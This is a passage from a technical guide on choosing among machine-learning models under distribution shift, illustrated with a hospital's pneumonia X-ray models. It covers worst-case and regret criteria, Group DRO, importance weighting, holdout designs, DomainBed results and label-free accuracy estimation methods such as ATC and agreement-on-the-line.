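Their remedy, DORO, ignores a small fraction of the highest losses before calculating the worst-case score. This can reverse a comparison. If the team ignores the worst tenth of cases for each of models F and G, this removes G's loss of 2.1 and makes G the better model, with a loss of 0.1 against F's 0.3. Ignoring that case is right if its label was wrong, but hides a serious failure if the patient was of a rare kind. No formula can distinguish these possibilities from the losses alone, and Zhai and colleagues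 prove a limit on what any method can achieve because the same data may be either clean or contaminated. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) reports that DORO's filter can fail even on the simple task of estimating a mean.

With a validation set, the team can instead check the labels by pooling the worst cases of all the candidates and having doctors relabel them without seeing any model's answers. The doctors should also relabel a random sample of the other cases, because correcting only the labels that models disagree with would make the models look more accurate than they are.

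Averaging by features also reduces the effect of scattered labelling errors, because they raise the loss about equally everywhere. It does not help if one group has much noisier labels than the rest, because that group will have the highest error under every candidate model, even if none of the models could do better on it.

### Largest error or largest regret

To allow for such differences, the team can compare regret instead of error. A model's regret in a scenario is its error minus the lowest error that any candidate achieves there. Suppose models H and J face three scenarios, and the third contains images too blurred for anyone to read well.

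| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, error | 5% | 8% | 26% | 26% |
| J, error | 12% | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| H, regret | 0 points | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| J, regret | 7 points | 5 | 0 | 7 |

Minimising the largest error selects J because it is one point better than H on the blurred images, whereas minimising the largest regret selects H, which is much better in the other two scenarios.

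*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows that noise alone can cause this disagreement. Its example task is to guess a number from one of two sources, with squared error as the loss. The first source always gives 0.1, and the second gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. A guess of 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.04 on the first source and 0.29 on the second, while a guess of 0.6 has 0.25 and 0.26. The guess of 0.6 therefore has the smaller maximum loss, but 0.25 of the loss on the second source is unavoidable. If regret is measured against the better of the two guesses on each source, the largest regret is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6.

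Another of their examples shows that regret can also lead to a poor choice. If we take the small difference they leave unspecified to be 1 percentage point, three models have the following errors, in percent.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0% | 100% | 60 points |
| Second model | 50% | 90% | 50 points |
| Third model | 51% | 40% | 51 points |

Minimising the largest regret selects the second model, although the third gives up only one point in the first scenario and gains 50 in the second. Agarwal and Zhang consider the third arguably the right choice. The result also depends on the first model, which nobody would deploy. Without it, the largest regret would be 50 points for the second model and 1 point for the third, so the third would be chosen. A team that uses regret should therefore remove unacceptable candidates first, and remember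 that one candidate's lucky score inflates the regret of the others.

Recent work supports both positions. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) studied ways of compressing data from several sources with unequal noise. Minimising the largest regret gave nearly the same solution as it would have without noise, and in these experiments it led to a lower worst-case error than minimising that error directly. In *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, Nietert and Kuhn (2026) prove that DRO is about as good as possible at limiting regret in linear regression when the shift is very small. For larger shifts, DRO can be much worse in some high-dimensional problems, while minimising regret directly still achieves the best possible rate. However, *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) points out that a decision chosen by regret may protect less against the worst case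 than one that ignores uncertainty, because it also pursues gains in favourable scenarios.

The hospital should compare the models by their largest error if some level of error is unacceptable whatever its cause. Regret is a better measure when one scenario is hard for every model and the hospital mainly wants to avoid mistakes that another candidate would not have made.

### Group DRO in training and in selection

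Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) developed Group DRO, a widely used way to train for the worst group, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The method minimises the highest average training loss of any named group over the model weights θ. The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group. At each step it draws an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by exp(s × loss), where s is a step size, and rescales the group weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on that example, with a larger adjustment when q_g is high, so groups with high losses gain influence.

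Minimising the worst-group training loss can fail in a large network that fits every training example almost perfectly. The loss is then near zero for all groups, so there is little left to reduce, even if the model does badly on new cases from a small group. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO needed strong regularisation, which limits how closely the network fits its training data. When they heavily penalised large weights or stopped training early, Group DRO's worst-group test accuracy rose well above that of ordinary training.

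They also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, because small groups are easier to overfit. Here n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, a group of 56 examples gets an extra 0.27 and a group of 3,500 gets 0.03, so training concentrates more on the small group.

A team can't compare candidates by this training objective, because it measures loss on examples the network has already fitted and changes with the value of C. For selection, the team should use worst-group loss or accuracy on the validation set, without the added terms. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) derives a guarantee for this rule. If the validation set measures every candidate's worst-group loss to within ε, the chosen model's true worst-group loss is at most 2ε above the lowest among the candidates, since the chosen model's measured loss may be up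 to ε too low and the best model's up to ε too high. With small groups, ε may be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

A team can use the worst-group score to choose among existing candidates without retraining them, however they were trained. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested worst-case measures for both training and selection on clinical data and found that no method consistently beat ordinary training. Simpler changes, such as balanced sampling or choosing ordinary models by their worst group, usually did better than DRO training. However, DRO scored 69.9 against 67.1 for ordinary training at the largest shift in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*. Where group labels are missing, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* uses worst-group validation accuracy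 on estimated groups to choose settings for the group-based methods it compares. Those choices depend on how well the estimated groups match the real ones.

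## Testing on data like those to come

Worst-case measures are useful when a team knows little about a coming shift except how large it might be. A hospital usually knows more. It may plan to open an intensive care ward, buy another X-ray machine or share its model with a second hospital, and the team can use each plan to design a more direct test of the candidates.

| What the hospital expects | A test for it |
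|---|---|
| More images from the portable machine | Give those images more weight in the validation average |
| Gradual change in patients and treatment | Use images taken after the training images |
| Use at another hospital | Use images from a hospital left out of training |
| A new make of machine | Label a sample of images from that machine |
| A different printed mark at the edge of each image | Alter the mark on existing images |

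### Three kinds of stress test

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes three kinds of stress test. One of them, the stratified test, divides ordinary test data by a feature, such as the type of machine, and compares a model's scores across the groups.

A shifted test measures average performance on data that differ from the source data in a chosen way. Testers can alter existing inputs, for example by pixelating photographs, or collect new ones under other conditions, such as with a different retinal camera. D'Amour and colleagues designed a shifted test for 15 models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. The timing of blood tests depends partly on ward routine, which varies between hospitals, so the researchers altered the recorded times in the test data to see how much each model relied on them.

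A contrastive test compares a model's answers to matched inputs that differ in one respect. For example, D'Amour and colleagues had language models rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". The difference between the two scores measures how strongly a model associates the job with one sex. They repeated this for many jobs and correlated the differences with the share of women in each job. Across 100 models that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, although all the models did about equally well on the ordinary task.

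The X-ray team could use a contrastive test to detect models that rely on the mark at the edge of the picture, erasing the mark from 500 images and counting how often each candidate changes its answer. Erasing the mark doesn't change the diagnosis, so the test needs no new labels. However, a model that always answers "no pneumonia" would pass, so the test is useful only for candidates that are already accurate. The team should also check that the editing leaves no visible trace, since a model might react to the trace rather than to the missing mark.

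### Weighting the validation examples

If the hospital expects only the mix of cases to change, it can reuse its validation set. Importance weighting multiplies each validation example by how much commoner its kind will be in use:

w(x) = p_target(x)/p_source(x),

where p_target and p_source are the frequencies of that kind of input in the target and source data. The estimated accuracy in use is the total weight of the examples a model gets right, divided by the total weight of all the examples. The table applies this to models A and B on 1,000 validation images, with rare cases rising from 10% to 50%.

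| | Common cases | Rare cases |
|---|---|---|
| Validation images | 900 | 100 |
| Weight | 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 |
| Model A right | 828 | 70 |
| Model B right | 810 | 86 |

The weights add up to 1,000, so A's weighted accuracy is (0.556 × 828 + 5 × 70)/1,000 = 81%, and B's is 88%. These match the averages for a hospital that takes half its images at the bedside.

The estimate is noisier than an ordinary average of 1,000 images, because half of the total weight falls on 100 of them. The effective sample size is a rough measure of this loss:

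n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw² = 1,000²/(900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360.

So the weighted average is about as reliable as an ordinary average of 360 images. The formula slightly understates the uncertainty for A. It implies a standard error of 2.1 points, but a direct calculation gives 2.3, because A's error rate is higher on the heavily weighted images (30%, against 8% on the others). If the rare cases were going to make up 90% of the total, the effective sample size would fall to about 123.

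The same method works when the frequency of a label changes. If pneumonia will be twice as common in winter but will look the same on an X-ray, the team can weight images by diagnosis instead of by machine.

When a shift involves many features, the team can't count the cases of each kind, but it can train a second model to tell source inputs from unlabelled target inputs. If this model gives an input a probability g of coming from the target, the input's weight is g/(1 − g) times the ratio of source to target inputs in the model's training data. The estimate becomes unreliable when the two sets are easy to tell apart, because a few validation examples then have almost all the total weight. Capping the weights reduces the noise but biases the estimate towards performance on the source data.

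Importance weighting fails completely in two situations. One is when the target data contain kinds of input that the validation set lacks. If the validation set has no images from the new machine, reweighting can't measure how well a model will do on them. The team may not notice, because the weighted average still looks like an ordinary accuracy figure.

Weighting by inputs also fails when the same input gets a different label in the target. A dry cough was a stronger sign of COVID-19 in 2020 than in 2022, so giving more weight to patients with a cough in the 2020 data would not show how well a model would do in 2022. If the team can forecast how a feature will relate to the label, it can weight by both together. In the coloured-digit example, colour matched the label in 85% of the training data but only 10% of the test data. Images where the two disagree would get a weight of 0.9/0.15 =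 6 and the others 0.1/0.85 ≈ 0.12, which would lower the score of a model that relies on colour.

### Holding out the latest period

When the hospital expects gradual change but can't predict what will change, it can test the candidates on its most recent images. *TabReD* (2024) introduced a collection of industrial datasets, covering such things as house prices and delivery times, and compared four kinds of model on them. It used both random test sets and test sets from a later period, with 15 seeds for each model. Scores generally varied more between seeds on the later data. The ranking of the models also changed, and XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, lost part of its lead over neural networks on several datasets.

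But holding out the latest period removes the most relevant examples from training. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, measured the effect of this on 11 methods, using the same datasets. They always tested on later data and changed only how they divided the earlier data between training and validation. A random division improved test scores by an average of 2.17% over holding out the latest period, but made results much less stable from run to run.

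Further experiments with three of the methods separated two causes. Training on data closer to the test period improved scores by 1.62%. With the training data held fixed, scores also improved by 0.59% when the gap between the training and validation periods was more similar in length to the gap between the training and test periods. The second result directly concerns model selection. It suggests that a team planning to use a model for a year should validate it on images taken up to a year after the training images.

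Cai and Ye's solution is to train on the most recent data and validate on the earliest. This improved scores by 2.18% and was much more stable than the random division. The method assumes that the data differ about as much going back in time as going forward, which would be a poor assumption for a hospital that has just replaced its machines.

A team choosing between training settings can also hold out the most recent data, pick the best settings, then retrain on all the data. That doesn't work for choosing between seeds, because retraining produces a new model that may lack the advantage of the one the team picked. For finished models, it is often best to label images taken since training ended, which doesn't reduce the training data. The team should leave out patients who also appear in the training set.

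### Holding out whole sites or sources

A hospital that plans to share its model can test how well the candidates transfer by leaving some sites out of training. *Segmentation of glioblastomas in early post-operative multi-modal MRI with deep neural networks*, a study of brain tumour scans from 12 hospitals, gives a practical design. The researchers set aside the 73 patients from one hospital as a test set, divided the other 11 hospitals into five groups, and trained five models, each with a different group for validation. This takes fewer training runs than leaving out each of the 11 hospitals in turn, and still no hospital contributes to both training and validation in the same run.

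Holding out sources can reveal a large drop in performance. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) evaluated classifiers that separate harmful prompts to language models from harmless ones, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. In ordinary cross-validation, with prompts from every dataset in both the training and test parts, one classifier had an AUC of 0.996. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. When Fomin instead held out each dataset in turn, treating two very similar ones as a single dataset, the AUC fell to 0.912.

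Part of the reason is that six of the datasets contained only harmful prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate model could identify the dataset with 96.6% accuracy. But on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, the average drop in accuracy was still 12.5 points.

The size of such a drop can depend on the measure. *A Source-Aware and Physically Interpretable Data-Driven Framework* predicts the energy needed to crack asphalt mixtures, using data from many publications. The predictions were accurate when the test samples came from the same publications as the training samples. But R² fell to −0.9 when the researchers held out groups of publications, and to −5.4 when they held out one source at a time. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and a negative value means worse predictions than always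 guessing the average. Yet the typical error was only about a quarter larger with single sources held out than with groups held out (0.344 against 0.273 kJ/m²). R² compares the errors with the variation inside the held-out data, so it can be very low for a single source with little variation. A team comparing candidates across sites should therefore also look at the errors themselves.

A large drop also doesn't mean the team should choose a different model. If every candidate loses eight points at a new site, their ranking stays the same.

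### Whether holdouts pick better models

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether holding out sources leads to better choices. Its benchmark, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. The study hid one domain at a time as the target and trained on the rest with nine methods, trying 20 random settings for each method. Repeating the whole study three times required training 45,900 networks.

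Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing the settings. The first uses validation images pooled from all the source domains. The second, leave-one-domain-out, omits each source domain in turn, averages the scores on the omitted domains, then retrains on all the source domains with the best settings. They included the third, which uses labelled images from the target, to show what was possible. The table gives target accuracy for ordinary training, which minimises average loss. The last column averages their results for the six datasets other than Colored MNIST, the set of coloured digits.

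| Rule for choosing | All seven datasets | Colored MNIST | The other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled source data | 67.0% | 52.0% | 69.5% |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8% | 34.2% | 68.7% |
| Target labels | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.7% |

Colored MNIST accounts for about 80% of the gap between pooled validation and leaving domains out. This artificial dataset has only three domains, so when one is the target and another is left out for validation, only one remains for training. Because colour's relation to the label is reversed in one of the three domains, a model may be trained on one relation and validated on the opposite one, which makes its score a poor guide to the final model. Without Colored MNIST, the gap is only 0.8 points, and the advantage of target labels over pooled validation shrinks from about 2 points to 1.2. Most of the remaining advantage comes from a dataset of wildlife photographs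 taken at different locations.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, made source validation more useful on Colored MNIST by pairing each image with one that had the opposite label but was similar in the features that varied between domains, such as colour. Colour barely predicts the label in the resulting set, so a model can't score well by relying on it. Their method averaged 71.2%, where the best possible score is 75%, but it also rebalanced the training data, so better selection explains only part of the gain.

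Later work gives little reason to prefer leaving domains out on image benchmarks. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) still chooses models by pooled source validation, and uses five of the DomainBed datasets, not including Colored MNIST. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a rule that combines the two approaches. It keeps the 16 best of 64 settings by pooled validation, then picks the one with the highest average accuracy on left-out domains after subtracting a penalty for variation between them. Zaveri developed the rule on two datasets, then tested it unchanged on two others. Across 14 target domains, it improved accuracy over pooled validation by an average of 0.10 points (95% interval −0.69 to +0.96), but did worse on nine of them.

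Zaveri suggests several possible reasons. The differences between the known domains may not resemble the difference between them and the target. Leaving a domain out also means that the models being scored are trained on less varied data than the final model. Random variation between training runs matters too. In 11 of the 14 comparisons in a follow-up analysis, the rule's choice beat the alternative with some seeds and lost with others.

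Medical data gave a different result in 2020. *A generalizable 29-mRNA neural-network classifier for acute bacterial and viral infections* used gene activity data from 18 clinical studies to compare two ways of choosing models: ordinary cross-validation and leaving out one study at a time. It then tested the chosen models on studies that had played no part in the choice. Leaving studies out gave more realistic estimates and, in most cases, better models. Having many sources might help, since leaving out one of many changes the training data less than leaving out one of three. But one of Zaveri's test datasets had ten domains, and the rule still did worse on seven of them. There is therefore good evidence that holding out whole sources helps estimate performance at a new site, but mixed evidence that it picks better models.

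Leave-one-domain-out validation also scores training settings, so it can't rank 50 finished models that were all trained with the same settings. To compare those models, the X-ray team needs data from at least one hospital that was left out of every model's training data.

Another approach is to keep the pooled source data but choose by something other than accuracy. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the checkpoints within half a point of the best source accuracy, then picked one for its low loss and good calibration on the source data. Across 360 training runs, this lowered average loss on the target. Target accuracy changed by +0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50. The rule is a reasonable tie-breaker if the hospital will use the model's stated probabilities, but there is no clear evidence that it improves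 accuracy.

### Labelling a sample from the target

A small labelled sample from the target avoids many of these assumptions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the easiest approach for someone who wants to classify cartoons is to collect and label a few. *Moment Alignment* (2025) argues that choosing models on target data is also more realistic, because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least some target data.

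The table shows how much the X-ray team would learn from a random sample at a hospital that takes half its images at the bedside, assuming the models disagree on 16% of images there.

| Images labelled | Standard error of B's accuracy (88%) | Standard error of B's lead | 95% interval for a lead of 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 points | 3.9 points | −0.7 to 14.7 |
| 300 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 to 11.5 |
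| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 4.6 to 9.4 |

With 100 labels, the interval includes zero, so the team couldn't rule out that A is better. But if B's true lead is 7 points, B would score higher than A in about 96% of such samples, so a team that had to choose one would usually choose correctly. If the true lead is 1 point, the better model would score higher in only about 60% of samples of 100 labels and about 79% of samples of 1,000.

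The weighted validation set from earlier gives B's lead a standard error of about 2.5 points, roughly what 260 new labels would give. So weighting is a good substitute for new labels if only the mix changes. New labels are more useful if the team suspects that the images themselves will differ.

The team can also save labels by labelling only the images on which the models disagree, since the others don't affect the difference in accuracy. If the hospital has 625 unlabelled images and the models disagree on 100, labelling those 100 measures B's lead as precisely as labelling all 625 would. The standard error is 1.6 points, compared with 3.9 for 100 images chosen at random. This doesn't show how accurate either model is, so the team still needs a random sample as its locked test set.

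Target labels help less when one model has to serve several target domains. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared choosing settings separately for each target domain with choosing one set for three domains together. In four experiments, choosing separately beat source validation by 0.07 to 1.26 points, while choosing for all three together beat it by 0.04 to 0.72 points.

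### When the forecast may be wrong

In all these tests, the hospital may be wrong about what its future data will look like. To address this, the team can write down several plausible scenarios before it sees any results, test the candidate models in each, and check whether its choice changes.

If only the share of portable-machine images is uncertain, the choice is easy, because B is better at any share above about 11%. It doesn't matter whether the true figure is 30% or 70%. The choice is harder when different scenarios favour different models. Suppose the hospital might also give its model to a second hospital, and the team labels 300 images from there.

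| Scenario | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 89.8% | 89.6% | −0.2 points |
| Half the images from the portable machine | 81% | 88% | +7 |
| Use at the second hospital | 87% | 84% | −3 |

B has the smaller maximum regret, 3 points against 7 for A. The team can also weight the scenarios by their probabilities. If exactly one of the three will happen, with probability p for the change in mix and r for the second hospital, B's expected lead is

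7p − 3r − 0.2(1 − p − r).

With p = 20%, B is the better choice unless r is above about 44%. The hospital's managers may be unable to say whether the chance of sharing the model is 15% or 30%, but B is better in either case. If they think the chance is close to 44%, the two models have almost the same expected accuracy, so the choice matters little on average.

Each scenario needs its own test, as Jordan's image models showed. D'Amour and colleagues ran stress tests on 100 language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the models' rankings were quite different between most pairs of tests.

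Scenario scores also have sampling error. If A and B disagree on 12% of the second hospital's images, the 95% interval for B's lead there runs from −6.9 to +0.9 points. At the lower end, with p = 20%, B would be the better choice only if r were below about 19%. The next batch of labels would therefore be most useful on images from the second hospital.

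## Choosing without labels from the target

The X-ray team may have to choose a model before anyone can label images from the second hospital. The team might have unlabelled images from there, or only its own source data. Liu and colleagues prove that, with only source data and no assumptions about the target, no rule can guarantee picking the better of two models that disagree on at least one input.

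The proof uses two hospitals where every case looks exactly like one image, on which A answers "pneumonia" and B answers "no pneumonia". At the first hospital, all the patients have pneumonia, so A is always right and B always wrong. At the second, none of them do, and the results are reversed. The team has the same source data whichever hospital it will serve, so a fixed rule chooses the same model for both and is wrong at one of them. Choosing at random can't guarantee better than an even chance of being right, because a rule that picks A with probability p is right with probability p at the first hospital and 1 − p at the second.

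No real hospital is like this, but the example shows that source data alone can't determine which model to choose. Unlabelled target images don't help either, because the two hospitals' images are identical and only the diagnoses differ. Every method below therefore assumes something about how the target's inputs relate to its labels.

One possible assumption is that images that look alike have the same chance of showing pneumonia in both places. If the validation set also contains every kind of image in the target, importance weighting then works. Another is that better models on the source stay better on the target. Liu and colleagues write the target performance of a model θ as

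T(θ) = ψ(S(θ)) + ε(θ),

where S(θ) is its source performance, ψ is an increasing function, and ε(θ) is the part of target performance that ψ leaves unexplained. Let ω be the largest difference in ε between any two candidates. The better model on the source is certain to be better on the target if its value of ψ(S) is higher by more than ω. For example, if each point of source accuracy is worth one point on the target and ω is 3 points, a source lead of 4 points carries over, but a lead of 0.2 points may not. Between tied models, the unexplained part usually decides which is better, and the team can't measure it without target labels.

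### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates a model's accuracy on unlabelled target data. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer. The method has three steps:

1. On the validation set, find the confidence threshold at which the share of images above it equals the model's accuracy. Model A got 1,796 of 2,000 images right, so its threshold is the level that 1,796 images exceed.
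2. Run the model on the unlabelled target images.
3. Take the share of those images above the threshold as the estimate of target accuracy.

The team repeats this for each candidate and ranks the candidates by their estimates. Each model has its own threshold, so a model gains no advantage from being more confident about everything. In experiments by Garg and colleagues, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

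The method works if confidence falls when accuracy falls. It can choose the wrong model if one candidate is confidently wrong on a kind of image that becomes more common. The table shows invented confidence figures for A and B, whose true accuracies on the portable machine are 70% and 86%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-machine images above the threshold | 89.2% | 90% |
| Portable-machine images above the threshold | 95% | 86% |
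| Estimated accuracy with 10% portable images | 89.8% | 89.6% |
| Estimated accuracy with 50% portable images | 92.1% | 88% |
| True accuracy with 50% portable images | 81% | 88% |

ATC predicts that A will improve and selects it, although A is 7 points worse. The team could catch this mistake by comparing confidence with accuracy on each machine in its validation data, but it couldn't do so for a machine it has no labelled images from.

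### Agreement and accuracy on the line

Another approach is to compare the candidates' answers. When two models disagree about an image, at least one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of the target images, their error rates must add up to at least 20%. This needs no assumption about the target, but it doesn't show which model makes the errors.

To estimate accuracy from agreement, researchers use a pattern called accuracy on the line. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, trace the idea to Miller and colleagues, who in 2021 plotted the source accuracy of many models against their target accuracy and found that the points often lay near a straight line. In 2022 Baek and colleagues described a similar line for how often pairs of models agree. Where both patterns hold, the two lines match, so the team can find the line without target labels:

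1. Calculate how often each pair of models agrees on the source validation images, and how often it agrees on the unlabelled target images.
2. Plot one figure against the other for all the pairs and fit a straight line.
3. Put each model's source accuracy into the equation of that line to predict its target accuracy.

If the line is 1.5 × source − 55, a model with 90% source accuracy should score 80% on the target. The predictions for A and B are 79.7% and 79.4%. As long as the line slopes upward, the models' predicted order is the same as their order on the source. In this simple form, the hospital can use the method to predict a ten-point drop, but not to break a tie. A version that also used how often each model agrees with the rest could separate tied models, but it would favour models that make the same mistakes, such as several that all rely on the mark at the edge of the picture.

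Source accuracy can predict target accuracy well across many models but almost not at all among the best of them. For example, the source accuracies of a varied collection of models might have a standard deviation of 5 points, with target accuracy rising on average one point for each point of source accuracy and residuals that have a standard deviation of 2 points. Source accuracy then explains 25/(25 + 4), or 86%, of the variance in target accuracy. But for two models half a point apart on the source, the difference between their residuals has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points, so the model with the higher source accuracy would do better on the target only about 57% of the time.

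Liu and colleagues used three image datasets. In each training run, they took the checkpoints within half a point of the best source accuracy and ranked them by source and by target accuracy. The average correlations between the two rankings were −0.05, 0.07 and 0.14 for the three datasets.

R² may be high even when the models don't follow a line. Mattioli and colleagues trained models on data from California to predict whether American workers earned more than $50,000, then tested them on people elsewhere. In some experiments, a language model first converted each person's record into a list of numbers. Many of the models trained on those lists gave the same answer for everyone. In one comparison between California and Puerto Rico, 62% of the models did this in both places. Their points all fell on one spot, which raised R² even though the remaining models followed no line. These useless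 models also appeared to be among the most accurate in Puerto Rico, because one answer was right for most people there. A team should therefore remove such models and look at the plot before relying on R².

### How well predicted rankings match real ones

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods for predicting performance without target labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies. The table shows some of the results for the four methods they considered best overall. Two of these are ATC and agreement. The others are neighbourhood invariance, which measures how often a model gives altered copies of an input the same label, and COTT, which compares the labels a model predicts on the target with the true labels in the validation data.

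| Target data | ATC | Agreement | Invariance | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (artificial corruptions) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-C (artificial corruptions) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions) | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides from other hospitals) | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds (waterbirds photographed on land) | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
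| CelebA (blond men) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.83 |
| CheXpert (worst group in chest X-rays) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 |

The methods did well on artificial corruptions, which most earlier studies had used to test them. They often did poorly on the subpopulation shifts in the last three rows. A negative correlation means that worse models tended to get better scores. On the chest X-rays, three of these four methods would have been worse than choosing at random.

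Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to misleading features. Models trained on CelebA tend to learn that blond people are women, so they confidently label blond men as not blond. As a check, Yu and colleagues divided another set of images by category, which creates subpopulations without a strong misleading feature. For the five methods they tested there, the average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the category.

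The test's design probably also contributed to COTT's results. Each subpopulation target is a single group whose members all have the same true label. A perfect model would predict that label for everyone, and COTT would score it poorly because those predictions differ so much from the mix of labels in the validation data. Few hospitals will face a target that extreme. Confident errors caused by a misleading feature are a more realistic danger, since they can also occur in an ordinary mix of patients.

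Even the high correlations are weak evidence that these methods can separate tied models. The benchmark's 57 CIFAR-10 models come from training 19 network architectures with three seeds each. A method that ranked the architectures perfectly but ordered each one's seeds at random would have an average rank correlation of about 0.998, if the seeds of each architecture were adjacent in the true accuracy ranking. A correlation of 0.95 or 0.99 is therefore possible without any ability to rank seeds. The mixture of architectures contains large differences in quality, which are easier to detect than differences between tied models, although Yu and colleagues consider a mixture more challenging than a single architecture.

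The X-ray team can test a method on a shift for which it already has labels. It could treat the portable-machine images as an unlabelled target, rank its 50 candidates with ATC, and then use the labels to check whether the ranking was right. Success wouldn't guarantee that the method would work at the second hospital, but failure would be a good reason not to use it.

### Breaking ties by loss and calibration

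If the team has no target images at all, it can still use the tie-breaking rule by Liu and colleagues, which has four steps:

1. Average each checkpoint's validation accuracy over the source domains, and keep those within 0.5 points of the best.
2. For each one kept, calculate the mean loss, using −ln p, and the calibration error, averaged over the possible labels.
3. Rescale both measures so that the best of the kept checkpoints scores 0 and the worst scores 1.
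4. Give each checkpoint the larger of its two rescaled scores, and choose the one with the lowest result. If two are equal, prefer higher source accuracy, then the earlier checkpoint.

The table applies the rule to three invented checkpoints, all within the tolerance.

| | Accuracy | Loss | Calibration error | Rescaled loss | Rescaled calibration error | Larger score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
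| K | 90.0% | 0.40 | 0.024 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| L | 89.8% | 0.34 | 0.020 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| M | 89.7% | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rule chooses L, which is good on both measures, although M has the lowest loss. But rescaling can exaggerate trivial differences. If only two checkpoints were kept, with losses of 0.300 and 0.301, they would still score 0 and 1.

Liu and colleagues chose the two measures and the tolerance using one dataset, then ran 360 tests on two others. Compared with choosing by source accuracy, the rule improved calibration on the target but reduced loss by only about 1% (0.030, with a 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.048). The average gain in accuracy was too small to rule out chance.

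Individual runs varied much more than the averages suggest. Across all 540 runs, including those on the development dataset, the rule lowered target accuracy by at least one point in 14.1%. It picked a different model from the one with the highest source accuracy in only 264 runs, so it lost a point or more in 29% of those. A tolerance of half a point on the source data therefore doesn't limit the loss on the target to half a point.

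Ranking the kept checkpoints by source loss and calibration together predicted their order on the target fairly well on one dataset, with an average rank correlation of 0.51, but hardly at all on the other two (0.09 and 0.11). Combining the two measures had no clear advantage over using loss or calibration error alone, so a team could use just one of them.

The accuracy filter in the first step is essential. When Liu and colleagues chose by calibration error alone on OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects in 65 classes, they ended up with the network from before any training on the task in about 95% of runs. Its accuracy was around 2%. Such a network gives every class a probability of about 1/65 and is right about one time in 65, so it is almost perfectly calibrated. Loss doesn't have this problem, because giving the true label a probability of 1/65 results in a high loss of ln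 65, or about 4.2. Choosing by loss alone gave an average target accuracy of 60.4%, close to the 60.9% from choosing by source accuracy.

A team that mainly wants better probabilities may gain more from temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor fitted on source data. It doesn't change the model's answers. In a separate experiment by Liu and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced the average target loss of the checkpoints with the highest source accuracy from 2.18 to 1.95. The checkpoints chosen by the four-step rule had slightly higher losses, 2.19 before scaling and 1.97 after.

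Leaving out source domains, which DomainBed tested for accuracy, may also help with calibration. Liu and colleagues tried it with two training methods on two datasets. On average, the gap between confidence and accuracy on the target was 2.8 percentage points smaller for checkpoints chosen this way than for those chosen by the four-step rule. Accuracy did not clearly differ, and the approach required many extra training runs.

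All these experiments compared checkpoints from a single run. They don't show whether loss or calibration can identify the more robust of two finished models with different seeds.

### Flatness of the loss surface

The loss surface describes how a model's loss changes as its weights change. A model is in a flat region if small changes to its weights barely raise the loss. The argument for preferring such a model is that a distribution shift moves the surface slightly, which should raise the loss less where the surface is flat.

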